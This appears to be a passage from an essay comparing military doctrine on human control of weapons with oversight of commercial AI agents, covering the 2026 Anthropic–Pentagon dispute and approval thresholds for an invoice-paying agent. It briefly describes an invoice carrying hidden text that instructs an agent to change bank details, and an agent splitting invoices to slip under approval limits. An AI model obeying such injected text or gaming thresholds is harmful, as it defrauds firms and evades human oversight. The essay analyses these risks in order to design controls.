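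However, the condition has six adjustable numbers, so it can be fitted to almost any practice after the fact. In 2003, two of Patriot's eleven engagements (18%) were against friendly aircraft. Under the ship's figures, commanders should have left the weapon on automatic, but they went back to having a person decide on each launch. Perhaps they placed a higher value on their pilots' lives than the one in the invented figures, or expected few further missiles. The condition is more reliable for predicting which way practice will move when one of the terms changes.

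The condition also doesn't explain why the main dispute over nuclear weapons was whether the president or a general should decide, since it treats the two as equivalent if both catch the same errors. Nor does it explain why the US Army kept relying on Patriot's automatic mode in a war with few enemy missiles and thousands of friendly flights. The condition assumes that an organisation knows its error rate, but the Army's confidence came from its experience in 1991 and from how it trained its crews. Culture can affect decisions in this way even when everyone is trying to weigh costs and risks.

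Finally, under the condition, a human decision has value only for the errors it prevents. If a machine never made mistakes, the president's approval would have no value. Someone who thinks only an elected leader may start a nuclear war would disagree, and so might a commander who wants a person to answer for each death.

### Good data and clear goals

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, give another explanation based on circumstances. They treat AI as a way to make statistical prediction easier. In Georgia Tech's summary of their argument, a decision needs data about the situation, a prediction from those data, a judgment about what to do given one's goals, and an action. As prediction gets easier, data and judgment become more valuable, because a prediction is of little use without them. Data and judgment may both be scarcer in war than in business.

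An insurer can check whether the software got a claim right, because it has records of millions of past claims and its policies specify what it should pay for. An army has much less information for judging whether a bridge is worth destroying. The enemy hides its troops and changes its methods, so last month's data may mislead. The army's own officers may also disagree about the goal, with one wanting to stop the enemy crossing today and another wanting to use the bridge next week. People can count a machine's errors only if they first agree what the right decision would have been, so the error rate, p, may not have a definite value.

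Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore conclude that AI will make people more important in war. They expect armed forces that adopt AI to become more complex organisations, and their data and judgment to become attractive targets for an enemy, according to the abstract quoted in Mind Matters' *Study* (2022). They foresee uncertainty, friction and persistent controversy rather than rapid wars between robots.

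This theory explains exceptions in both fields without assuming that officers and managers think differently. Navies let a machine handle a missile heading for a ship because the radar data are good and the goal is obvious. An insurer has good reason to keep human fraud investigators, since fraudsters hide and adapt like a military enemy.

The article is better at explaining where automation will work than where organisations will try it. An army losing a war may release drones that select their own targets over a town even when its data are poor, and a firm in a hurry can make the same kind of mistake. The article also came out before AI agents were in common use. Agents can now propose plans as well as make predictions, so the boundary between prediction and judgment is less clear than it was in 2022. But an agent that drafts three plans for the bridge does not determine which goal the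 army should pursue.

### Weapons and driverless vehicles

American policy seems to show the contrast most clearly, because it requires human judgment for weapons but no longer assumes that a vehicle has a human driver. Firlej and Taeihagh compared the policies on weapons and driverless vehicles using public documents from 2012 to 2018. They distinguish direct control, in which a person can intervene while the machine operates, from indirect control, in which people shape its behaviour beforehand through design and testing.

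Seen this way, the policies are more alike than their wording suggests. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons relied heavily on indirect control. When the military need was urgent, officials could waive the testing and the requirement that a weapon stop or get further input from its operator if it could not complete an attack as intended. Firlej and Taeihagh conclude that only the legal review was binding.

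American rules for self-driving cars depended on the state. Illinois and Connecticut required a driver in the seat who was ready to take over. California allowed empty cars but required manufacturers to connect them to remote operators who could take control. Florida and Arizona required no driver. In every state, carmakers had the same financial interest in removing the driver, so differences in law explain this variation better than differences in commercial motive. Firlej and Taeihagh consider California's model similar to American weapons policy, because both combine requirements for reliable design with a human who can intervene as a last resort.

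Some of the contrast remains. No rule for cars was comparable to the directive's standard of appropriate human judgment. States cared mainly about safety and treated the human driver as a temporary backup. This may be partly because there is little reason to keep a driver once a car is safe enough, whereas a weapon is meant to kill people, so even perfect accuracy doesn't settle whether to attack.

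The comparison is also between rules an organisation wrote for itself and rules a government wrote for others. The Pentagon will use the weapons it regulates and will suffer if they fail, whereas the Department of Transportation was giving voluntary guidance to companies whose cars it would never operate.

### Reviewing AI-written code

Software development allows a closer comparison, because armed forces and firms do nearly the same task. The Pentagon's guidance on AI-assisted software development took effect on 8 September 2026. MeriTalk reports that it requires a person to approve AI-generated changes to security-critical or safety-critical functions and treats all AI-generated code as unverified input. Development teams remain fully accountable for the code and must record which AI models and versions they used.

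The guidance also describes AI as a "force multiplier" for speed and quality, much the same reason firms give for using it. It requires the strictest human check where a mistake would do the most damage. Amazon reportedly did the same in March, when it required two reviewers for changes to its critical systems. For this task, the military and a commercial firm handled a similar problem in much the same way.

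Amazon's requirement was temporary, whereas the Pentagon's is a standing rule for a whole department. But people may not do what a rule requires. Reviewers at the business software company that doubled its output could not keep up with the code, and Pentagon programmers could face the same difficulty. Somebody has to count how much is reviewed to find out, in armed forces as well as in firms.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

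In 2026 Anthropic sought a limit on autonomous weapons and the Pentagon refused it, a reversal of the usual roles of company and military. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's AI model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

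According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon told Anthropic in autumn 2025 to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but insisted on keeping two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

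The Pentagon held that the law already limits what armed forces may do, and that a supplier should not add its own limits. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. On 24 February he told Amodei that the company's concerns were understandable, but that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, which would treat it as a danger to national security, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which would treat it as essential to national security, to make it supply Claude without the limits.

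Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, but gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to defence. In early March the Pentagon formally labelled the company a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the two labels in different courts.

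| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the label | A 2010 law on military procurement | A 2018 law on supply chain security |
| First ruling | 26 March, for Anthropic | 8 April, refusing to suspend the label |
| Main ruling | 27 August: the label is unlawful | 25 September: the label is lawful, by two judges to one |
| Later events | Ruling still in effect in late September | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October |

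In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, in violation of the First Amendment. She accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers, but not that it may punish one in this way. A Pentagon memo had claimed that Anthropic wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any control beyond its usage limits. Emil Michael, the Pentagon technology chief who wrote the memo, later said he was referring to a December 2025 meeting where, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would need to call them in real time for permission to make an exception.

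The judges in Washington, who were applying a different law, took a different view. They held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", although they did not doubt the company's good intentions, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. In their view, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse work that the Pentagon considered authorised. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson disagreed, writing that the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

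The courts also described Anthropic's power differently. Lin found that the limits for military users existed only in the contract, and that Anthropic could neither see what the Pentagon did with Claude nor switch it off. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority in Washington stressed that Anthropic builds restrictions into the model itself, and that these had more than once stopped Claude from completing tasks for government users. Lin attributed one such incident, at a public health agency, to the agency's use of the ordinary commercial version. If her description is right, Anthropic's "veto" over military use was only the right to object to a breach of contract.

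The Washington ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department, but does not bar Claude from the rest of the government. On 18 November the Trump administration urged the full court not to rehear the case (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and two days later the court had still not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to rehear the case because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

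### A refusal of limits or a defence of authority

The dispute seems at first to refute the idea that commanders are careful and firms are not. Anthropic lost a large customer because it would not let its model be used to kill without human supervision. It told the Washington court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At least one firm therefore had a motive that outweighed a great deal of money.

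But in the review condition, Anthropic's customer would have paid the operators who approve each strike (c) and borne the military consequences of the delay (d). A firm may find it easier to insist on human decisions when somebody else bears the burden. Anthropic was also unusual, since Hegseth said that other suppliers had never raised its concerns. And although it had insisted on a person for lethal decisions, in August 2026 it made it the default for its coding agent to run most routine commands without asking the user each time. This suggests that even for a firm with strong views on safety, whether to require a human decision depends on what is being decided.

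The Pentagon may instead have been defending its own authority against a supplier. Trump and Hegseth objected to a company telling the armed forces how to fight. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon also said it did not intend to use Claude for either disputed purpose. The presidential memorandum NSPM-11 later required that no company be able to disable AI that troops depend on. Getto claims that the military considered a human in the loop an unacceptable delay, but in the parts of Michael's memo that Lin quotes, Michael objects to a role for Anthropic, not to soldiers approving strikes.

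OpenAI's contracts seem to support this reading too. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the company says they forbid the Pentagon to use its technology to direct autonomous weapons. If so, the Pentagon accepted from one supplier something close to the limit it had refused from another. But this is OpenAI's own description, and Amodei reportedly dismissed the deal's safeguards as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. Much would depend on who decides whether a particular use breaks the contract.

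Authority is probably only part of the explanation. A customer that will never use Claude in autonomous weapons loses little by promising not to, unless it wants to keep the option. In November, Michael complained on CNBC that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, and said the department's suppliers needed AI for such work (Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). His complaint went well beyond the two limits in the court record, which suggests that the Pentagon also wanted more freedom in how it used AI. If Lin is right, political anger explains the severity of the sanctions better than military doctrine does, although the Pentagon had demanded "all lawful uses" months before the public quarrel.

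Both readings weaken the objection about motives. If the Pentagon wanted the option of using Claude in autonomous weapons, a military was less cautious than its supplier. If it was protecting its authority, a commander's wish for control can work against human approval as well as for it. A general who refuses to hand a decision to a machine may also refuse an outside rule that forbids him to do so, much as the Joint Chiefs resisted coded locks on nuclear weapons.

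The revision of Directive 3000.09 may help show which reading is right. If the Pentagon adopts the prohibition Anthropic wanted, it objected mainly to a supplier setting the limit. If the Pentagon makes lethal autonomous weapons easier to approve, it probably objected to the limit as well.

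## Which parts of weapons doctrine carry over to commercial AI agents

Most parts of weapons doctrine have a workable equivalent for an AI agent that moves money or changes production systems. Limits that work without daily human attention carry over best, because a firm that doesn't want a human check can easily leave it in the written policy and stop performing it.

### How proponents use weapons history

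Writers who cite weapons history in favour of limits on AI mostly do so briefly. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue against agents that can write and run their own code beyond the limits people have given them. They review fourteen values, including accuracy, privacy and safety, and find that the risks to people grow as users give up control. In one paragraph of their conclusion, they draw "a sobering lesson about the risks of ceding human control to autonomous systems" from the nuclear false alarm of 1980, which people caught by comparing warning systems. They discuss autonomous weapons in another paragraph, but as a controversial technology rather than an example of restraint.

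Mitchell and colleagues make only slight use of this history, and the objection about motives hardly affects their argument. They claim that a person with independent evidence can catch a machine's mistake, which is true whatever the reason for employing the person. Their claim doesn't assume that firms will behave like armies. The case is weaker evidence about ceding control, because the American warning computers never had the power to launch anything.

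In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) calls on governments to prevent the development of autonomous, general-purpose AI that outperforms people. Aguirre, a physicist, heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. He writes that governments can set limits "as we have for nuclear technologies, weapons of mass destruction, space weapons", among other things. One of his military examples, given in a footnote, is cloned or genetically engineered soldiers. Armies could probably create them, he writes, but "have chosen not to do this, rather than being prevented by others". He adds that attempts to stop major powers from developing something they badly want have a poor record. The footnote supports the objection more than his proposal, because it implies that restraint depends on what the powerful organisation wants.

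Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, gives a much longer list of cases in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). States considered or began between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological "death dust". His cases all concern whether to build or deploy a technology, not who decides to fire a weapon that already exists. Maas lists "no intermediate profitable use cases" among the features that seem to have made past restraint easier, and he thinks such features are absent or weaker for AI; a company can profit immediately from an agent that handles invoices, for example.

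One of his commercial cases is more encouraging. Nobody in England pursued mechanised sawmills for centuries because many people wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. If that explanation is right, even people who stand to profit will hold back when they expect the law to stop them.

### What a precedent can show

A precedent can support three separate claims: that a limit is technically workable, that organisations will adopt it voluntarily, and that it will last under competition. A difference in motive most weakens the claim about voluntary adoption.

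Motive does not affect whether a limit can work, since a coded lock works the same way whatever its owner wants. Different circumstances are a bigger obstacle to applying weapons doctrine to commercial agents. Nobody has ordered a nuclear attack since 1945, while a payments agent may need hundreds of decisions a day. A procedure that gives two people time to check one launch order may be useless for a queue of invoices.

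The objection is largely right about voluntary adoption. If commanders kept people in decisions because they wanted control, firms that don't want that control have no reason to follow their example. But the military record was never strong evidence of voluntary restraint. Kennedy imposed locks on nuclear weapons that the Joint Chiefs opposed, and the Army embraced the Patriot missile system's automatic mode after 1991.

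Motive matters less for whether a limit lasts, because competition can push rivals to abandon a rule they all like. Firms have an advantage over armies here, because a government can bind all of them, inspect their records and fine them, while no authority can do this to two armies at war. In the invented example, the insurer that kept its reviewers spent a dollar more per decision than its rival. If the law makes both insurers keep reviewers, the careful one has no disadvantage unless customers can switch to a foreign company.

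### Doctrine part by part

| Part of doctrine | Equivalent for an agent | Who pays | If the firm would rather avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named person who answers for the action | An executive signs for what the agent may do | The firm, plus the executive if things go wrong | Works if the law sets the executive's powers |
| Two-person approval | Two employees release a large payment or approve the deletion of a database | The firm, in wages and delay | Easily turns into one decision and a formality |
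| Testing before fielding | Trials with forged invoices or on a copy of the live system | The developer and the firm | Works if an outsider can repeat the tests |
| Senior review of new autonomy | Directors approve each new type of action the agent may take alone | The firm, mostly in delay | Weak, because the directors gain by approving |
| Limits on place and duration | Low balances, approved payees, permissions that expire | The firm, but not much | Works if a bank or cloud provider enforces them |
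| Waivers | An emergency override | Whoever suffers from the errors it lets through | Fails unless waivers expire and an outsider sees them |

Naming a responsible person takes little work because one signature covers every action the agent takes. Since 2002, American law has similarly required the chief executive and finance chief of a listed company to certify its financial reports, and they can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones. A firm that wants to avoid the duty will name a junior employee who can't change how the agent works but takes the blame when it fails, a position known as a "moral crumple zone". A rule can prevent this by requiring that the named person have the power to set the agent's permissions and switch it off.

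Two-person approval comes from nuclear doctrine, and Directive 3000.09 does not require it for autonomous weapons. Companies have long used it for payments, with one employee entering a payment and another releasing it. An agent can weaken this control without anyone deciding to weaken it. Once the agent enters the payments, the employee who releases them is the only person involved, although the written procedure still has two steps.

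Extra approvers also help little if they all misunderstand the same thing. In August 2020 Citibank meant to send about $8 million in interest to lenders to the cosmetics company Revlon, but sent nearly $900 million. All three people who approved the transfer were wrong about which boxes to tick in the software. Some lenders kept about $500 million until an appeal court ruled for Citibank in 2022. Two reviewers who each catch 20% of errors will together catch 36% if they work independently. If one simply follows the other, they still catch only 20% and cost twice as much as one reviewer.

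Weapons-testing requirements carry over well to commercial agents. The U.S. Department of Defense's directive calls for tests against an enemy who adapts. For a payments agent, that enemy is a fraudster, who might send an invoice with hidden text telling the agent to change a supplier's bank details. The developer can test for such tricks once for all its customers, but each firm has to test its agent's connections to its own systems, because only the firm knows what the agent can access. The department also requires tests after a weapon's software changes, to confirm that critical safety features still work. Retesting is even more important for agents because developers may replace the underlying model several times a year, so a firm that tested its agent in March may be running a different model in June.

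The Pentagon's senior officials review types of weapons rather than individual shots, so a similar review by a firm's directors would add little to the cost of each action. But the directors would be judging a proposal that saves their own company money. They might also never hear of the proposal, since an engineer can often remove an approval step by changing a setting. The Pentagon's directive deals with a similar problem by requiring officials to document, before formal development and again before fielding, why a weapon qualifies to skip the senior review. A firm could keep the same kind of record for its agents, and an auditor could compare it with the agents' actual settings.

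Limits on place and duration are the easiest part to copy. Miller's commander confined her anti-tank weapon to certain roads at certain hours. A firm can give its agent an account that holds $50,000, a list of approved payees, and permissions that expire at 6 p.m. On production systems, it can let the agent change one server in a hundred and make it wait an hour before changing the rest. If the firm refills the account once a day, the agent cannot lose more than $50,000 in a day. The firm can raise the limit when it becomes inconvenient, so the limit is more reliable if the bank enforces it and takes a few days to process any increase.

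Aguirre describes cruder limits that chip makers could build into hardware. A chip could run only in an approved location, or stop after a set amount of computation until somebody renews its licence. These limits could restrict where and how long a model runs, but could not distinguish a correct payment from a wrong one.

Waivers are the part of weapons doctrine that carries over least well to commercial AI agents. Only a few senior Pentagon officials can request one for an urgent military need, though the directive sets no expiry date. In business, almost any delay is urgent to somebody, so a sales director who could waive approvals would probably do so every week. In a real emergency such as an outage, waiting an hour for a second approver can do more damage than a bad repair, although Knight Capital's engineers made their failure worse with a hurried repair. A firm could make waivers expire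 after a day and send each one to its auditor, but it has little reason to do so unless somebody requires it.

### An agent that pays suppliers

Suppose a manufacturer uses an agent to pay 500 supplier invoices a day. The agent reads each invoice, compares it with the order and prepares the transfer. The strictest rule that applies to a payment determines who must approve it.

| Payment | Who decides | Number per day | Staff time per day |
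|---|---|---|---|
| Under $2,000, known supplier, matches an order | The agent | 450 | None |
| $2,000 to $100,000, or no matching order | One person | 45 | 4 hours 30 minutes, at 6 minutes each |
| Over $100,000, or new or changed bank details | Two people | 5 | 3 hours 20 minutes, at 20 minutes per person |

The approvals take nearly eight hours a day, about one full-time job split between at least two people. Spending six minutes on every invoice would take 50 hours a day.

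Annett and Giordano (2026), two researchers at the US National Defense University, propose a similar arrangement for military AI in *Losing the Loop*. Humans would have to approve actions at "defined escalation thresholds" and would be more deeply involved as the risk rises, and there would be logs that others can audit. Annett and Giordano consider passive monitoring insufficient, so they would probably object to a supervisor who only watched the 450 automatic payments. The manufacturer would do better to rely on the account's balance for those payments.

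A threshold for single payments is easy to evade. A fraudster on the list of known suppliers can send 80 invoices for $1,875 instead of one for $150,000. The agent might also split a large invoice itself if its instructions reward prompt payment and do not forbid splitting. The rule therefore has to cover the total a supplier receives in a week as well as the size of each transfer.

A firm can calculate the volume at which review becomes nominal. The person who approves the middle group of payments has 270 minutes a day to check 45. If she needs at least three minutes to compare an invoice with the order and the delivery record, she can check at most 90. She reaches that limit when the company's total doubles to 1,000 invoices a day. At 5,000 a day, she has 36 seconds for each payment and can do little more than click. Her attention may fade sooner, as the testers' did in Anthropic's experiment.

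At 1,000 invoices a day, the company can hire a second reviewer, let the agent decide larger payments by itself, or do nothing, which costs least at first. Letting the agent decide payments up to $5,000 is safer than doing nothing, because managers then know the machine is deciding and can reduce the account's balance to match. They can also program the system to hold any payment that no person has had time to check. Suppliers will then complain about late payments, which will show managers that they have too few reviewers.

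The manufacturer would probably adopt most of these rules without being forced to, and without a commander's motive, because it loses any money it sends to a fraudster. Suppose one in 200 requests to change a supplier's bank details is fraudulent and the average payment is $60,000. The average loss is then $300 per request. If two reviewers catch 60% of the frauds, they save an average of $180 per request for about $27 in wages at $40 an hour.

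The rules don't protect a supplier whose valid invoice the agent rejects. No money moves, so no threshold applies. A small workshop that is owed $8,000 may not be able to find a person to complain to. The manufacturer keeps money it owes, just as an insurer does when it wrongly refuses a claim, so it has little reason to pay someone to look for these errors. It would take an outside rule to make the manufacturer assign a person to review every rejection that a supplier disputes.

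### What could replace a commander's motive

Strict liability makes a company pay for the damage it causes even if no one was careless. Aguirre wants it for AI systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable, and notes that American law already applies it to very hazardous materials such as explosives and gasoline. He would also make the liability joint and several, so a victim could recover the whole loss from any of the responsible companies, which would then divide it among themselves. The workshop would not have to prove what went wrong inside the model, and if the firm that used the agent was bankrupt, the developer would have to pay. Aguirre expects lawsuits to take years and end in fines that large companies hardly notice, so he would also make some executives personally liable.

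His scheme would not change much for a payments agent, however. He offers a "safe harbor", meaning ordinary fault-based liability, to developers who show that a system is weak, narrow or passive, and an agent that only pays invoices is narrow. The scheme targets much more capable systems, whose developers could qualify for the safe harbor by building them to leave decisions to people.

Compulsory insurance addresses the problem of firms that are too small to pay for their accidents. The hypothetical start-up should expect one $100 million accident per century, so full coverage would cost it at least $1 million a year. A reviewer who caught a fifth of the errors would lower the premium by $200,000 and cost $50,000, so the start-up would now employ her. But this works only if the insurer can tell whether she really reviews anything. If the premium is the same with or without her, the start-up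 has even less reason to employ her than it had without insurance, because the insurer now pays for its accidents.

Licensing lets the state require a human decision even when that loses the firm money, as American law does for reactor operators. Aguirre proposes a licence for each tier of capability, with simple notification at the bottom and quantitative safety guarantees before development at the top. He thinks governments can introduce liability quickly while they build such a system, but that liability alone cannot prevent large-scale harm. Licensing every firm that automates its invoices would be far too expensive, so licensing makes more sense for the few agents that could cause a disaster.

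An outside auditor can detect when human oversight exists only on paper, but a regulator who reads only a company's written procedures will miss it. The auditor can, for example, send fifty forged invoices to a manufacturer and count how many its staff stop. The usual weakness of such audits is that the company chooses and pays the auditor. Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000 and approved accounts that concealed large debts.

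### The White House accord and California's SB 53

At the end of September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four commitments. Each company will:

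1. monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways";
2. empower an internal team to check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
3. have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the controls;
4. designate an independent committee of its board to oversee all of this.

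None of the accord's four provisions requires a person to approve anything an agent does. A customer could connect a signatory's model to its bank account and remove every approval step, and the developer would still be in compliance. A wrong payment would not count as unintended access if the customer had given the agent access to the account. Like weapons doctrine, the accord makes senior people answer for the controls and has outsiders check them, but it leaves decisions about particular actions to whoever uses the model.

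The accord also lacks the means to overcome a company's reluctance. It establishes no common auditor and specifies no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. On 3 December, officials met the companies to set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim to" have had a board committee review their compliance by 31 January. According to the accord, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

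California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, does have legal force. Large developers of the most powerful models must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks and theft that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The law does not require human approval of any action either. The manufacturer's agent, with $50,000 in its account, is far below the threshold.

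### Many agents with many owners

No ministry could inspect each AI agent as the Pentagon reviews each new type of weapon, because agents belong to thousands of companies, and any of those companies can start a hundred more in an afternoon. The United States has a few thousand nuclear warheads, all controlled by one government with one president.

This is a good objection to checks on individual agents, but a weaker one to limits on what they can access. If a firm runs a thousand copies of its payments agent on one account holding $50,000, they can lose at most $50,000 before somebody refills it. A regulator could also set rules for a type of use, such as payments to new bank details, regardless of how many agents a firm runs.

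Proponents can also reply that most of these agents come from a few developers. Aguirre argues that governments could enforce limits on computing power through a handful of firms, because one company, ASML, makes the machines that etch advanced AI chips and another, TSMC, manufactures the vast majority of those chips. Agent developers are more numerous than these firms but still few. If they all made their agents ask a person before paying a new supplier, they could change the practice of thousands of companies with one software update.

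But developers can use the same power to reduce supervision, as Anthropic did when it made its unsupervised option the default. They have a reason to, because they earn more when customers' agents do more work. Firms can also run openly published models on their own computers, where no developer can enforce a setting. A customer who finds the approval step annoying can give the agent the approver's password. Kennedy's science adviser saw the same problem with lock codes kept beside the weapon.

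Banks and cloud providers are in a better position, because they control the payment account or the server, whichever model the agent uses. A bank can refuse a first transfer to a new account until a named person confirms it on their own phone. Some cloud providers already let customers require a second person's approval before anyone weakens the protection of their backups. These controls are mostly optional, and a bank that imposed them alone might lose impatient customers to competitors. A banking regulator could impose them on every bank at once, and it would have far fewer companies to supervise than if it regulated the owners of agents.
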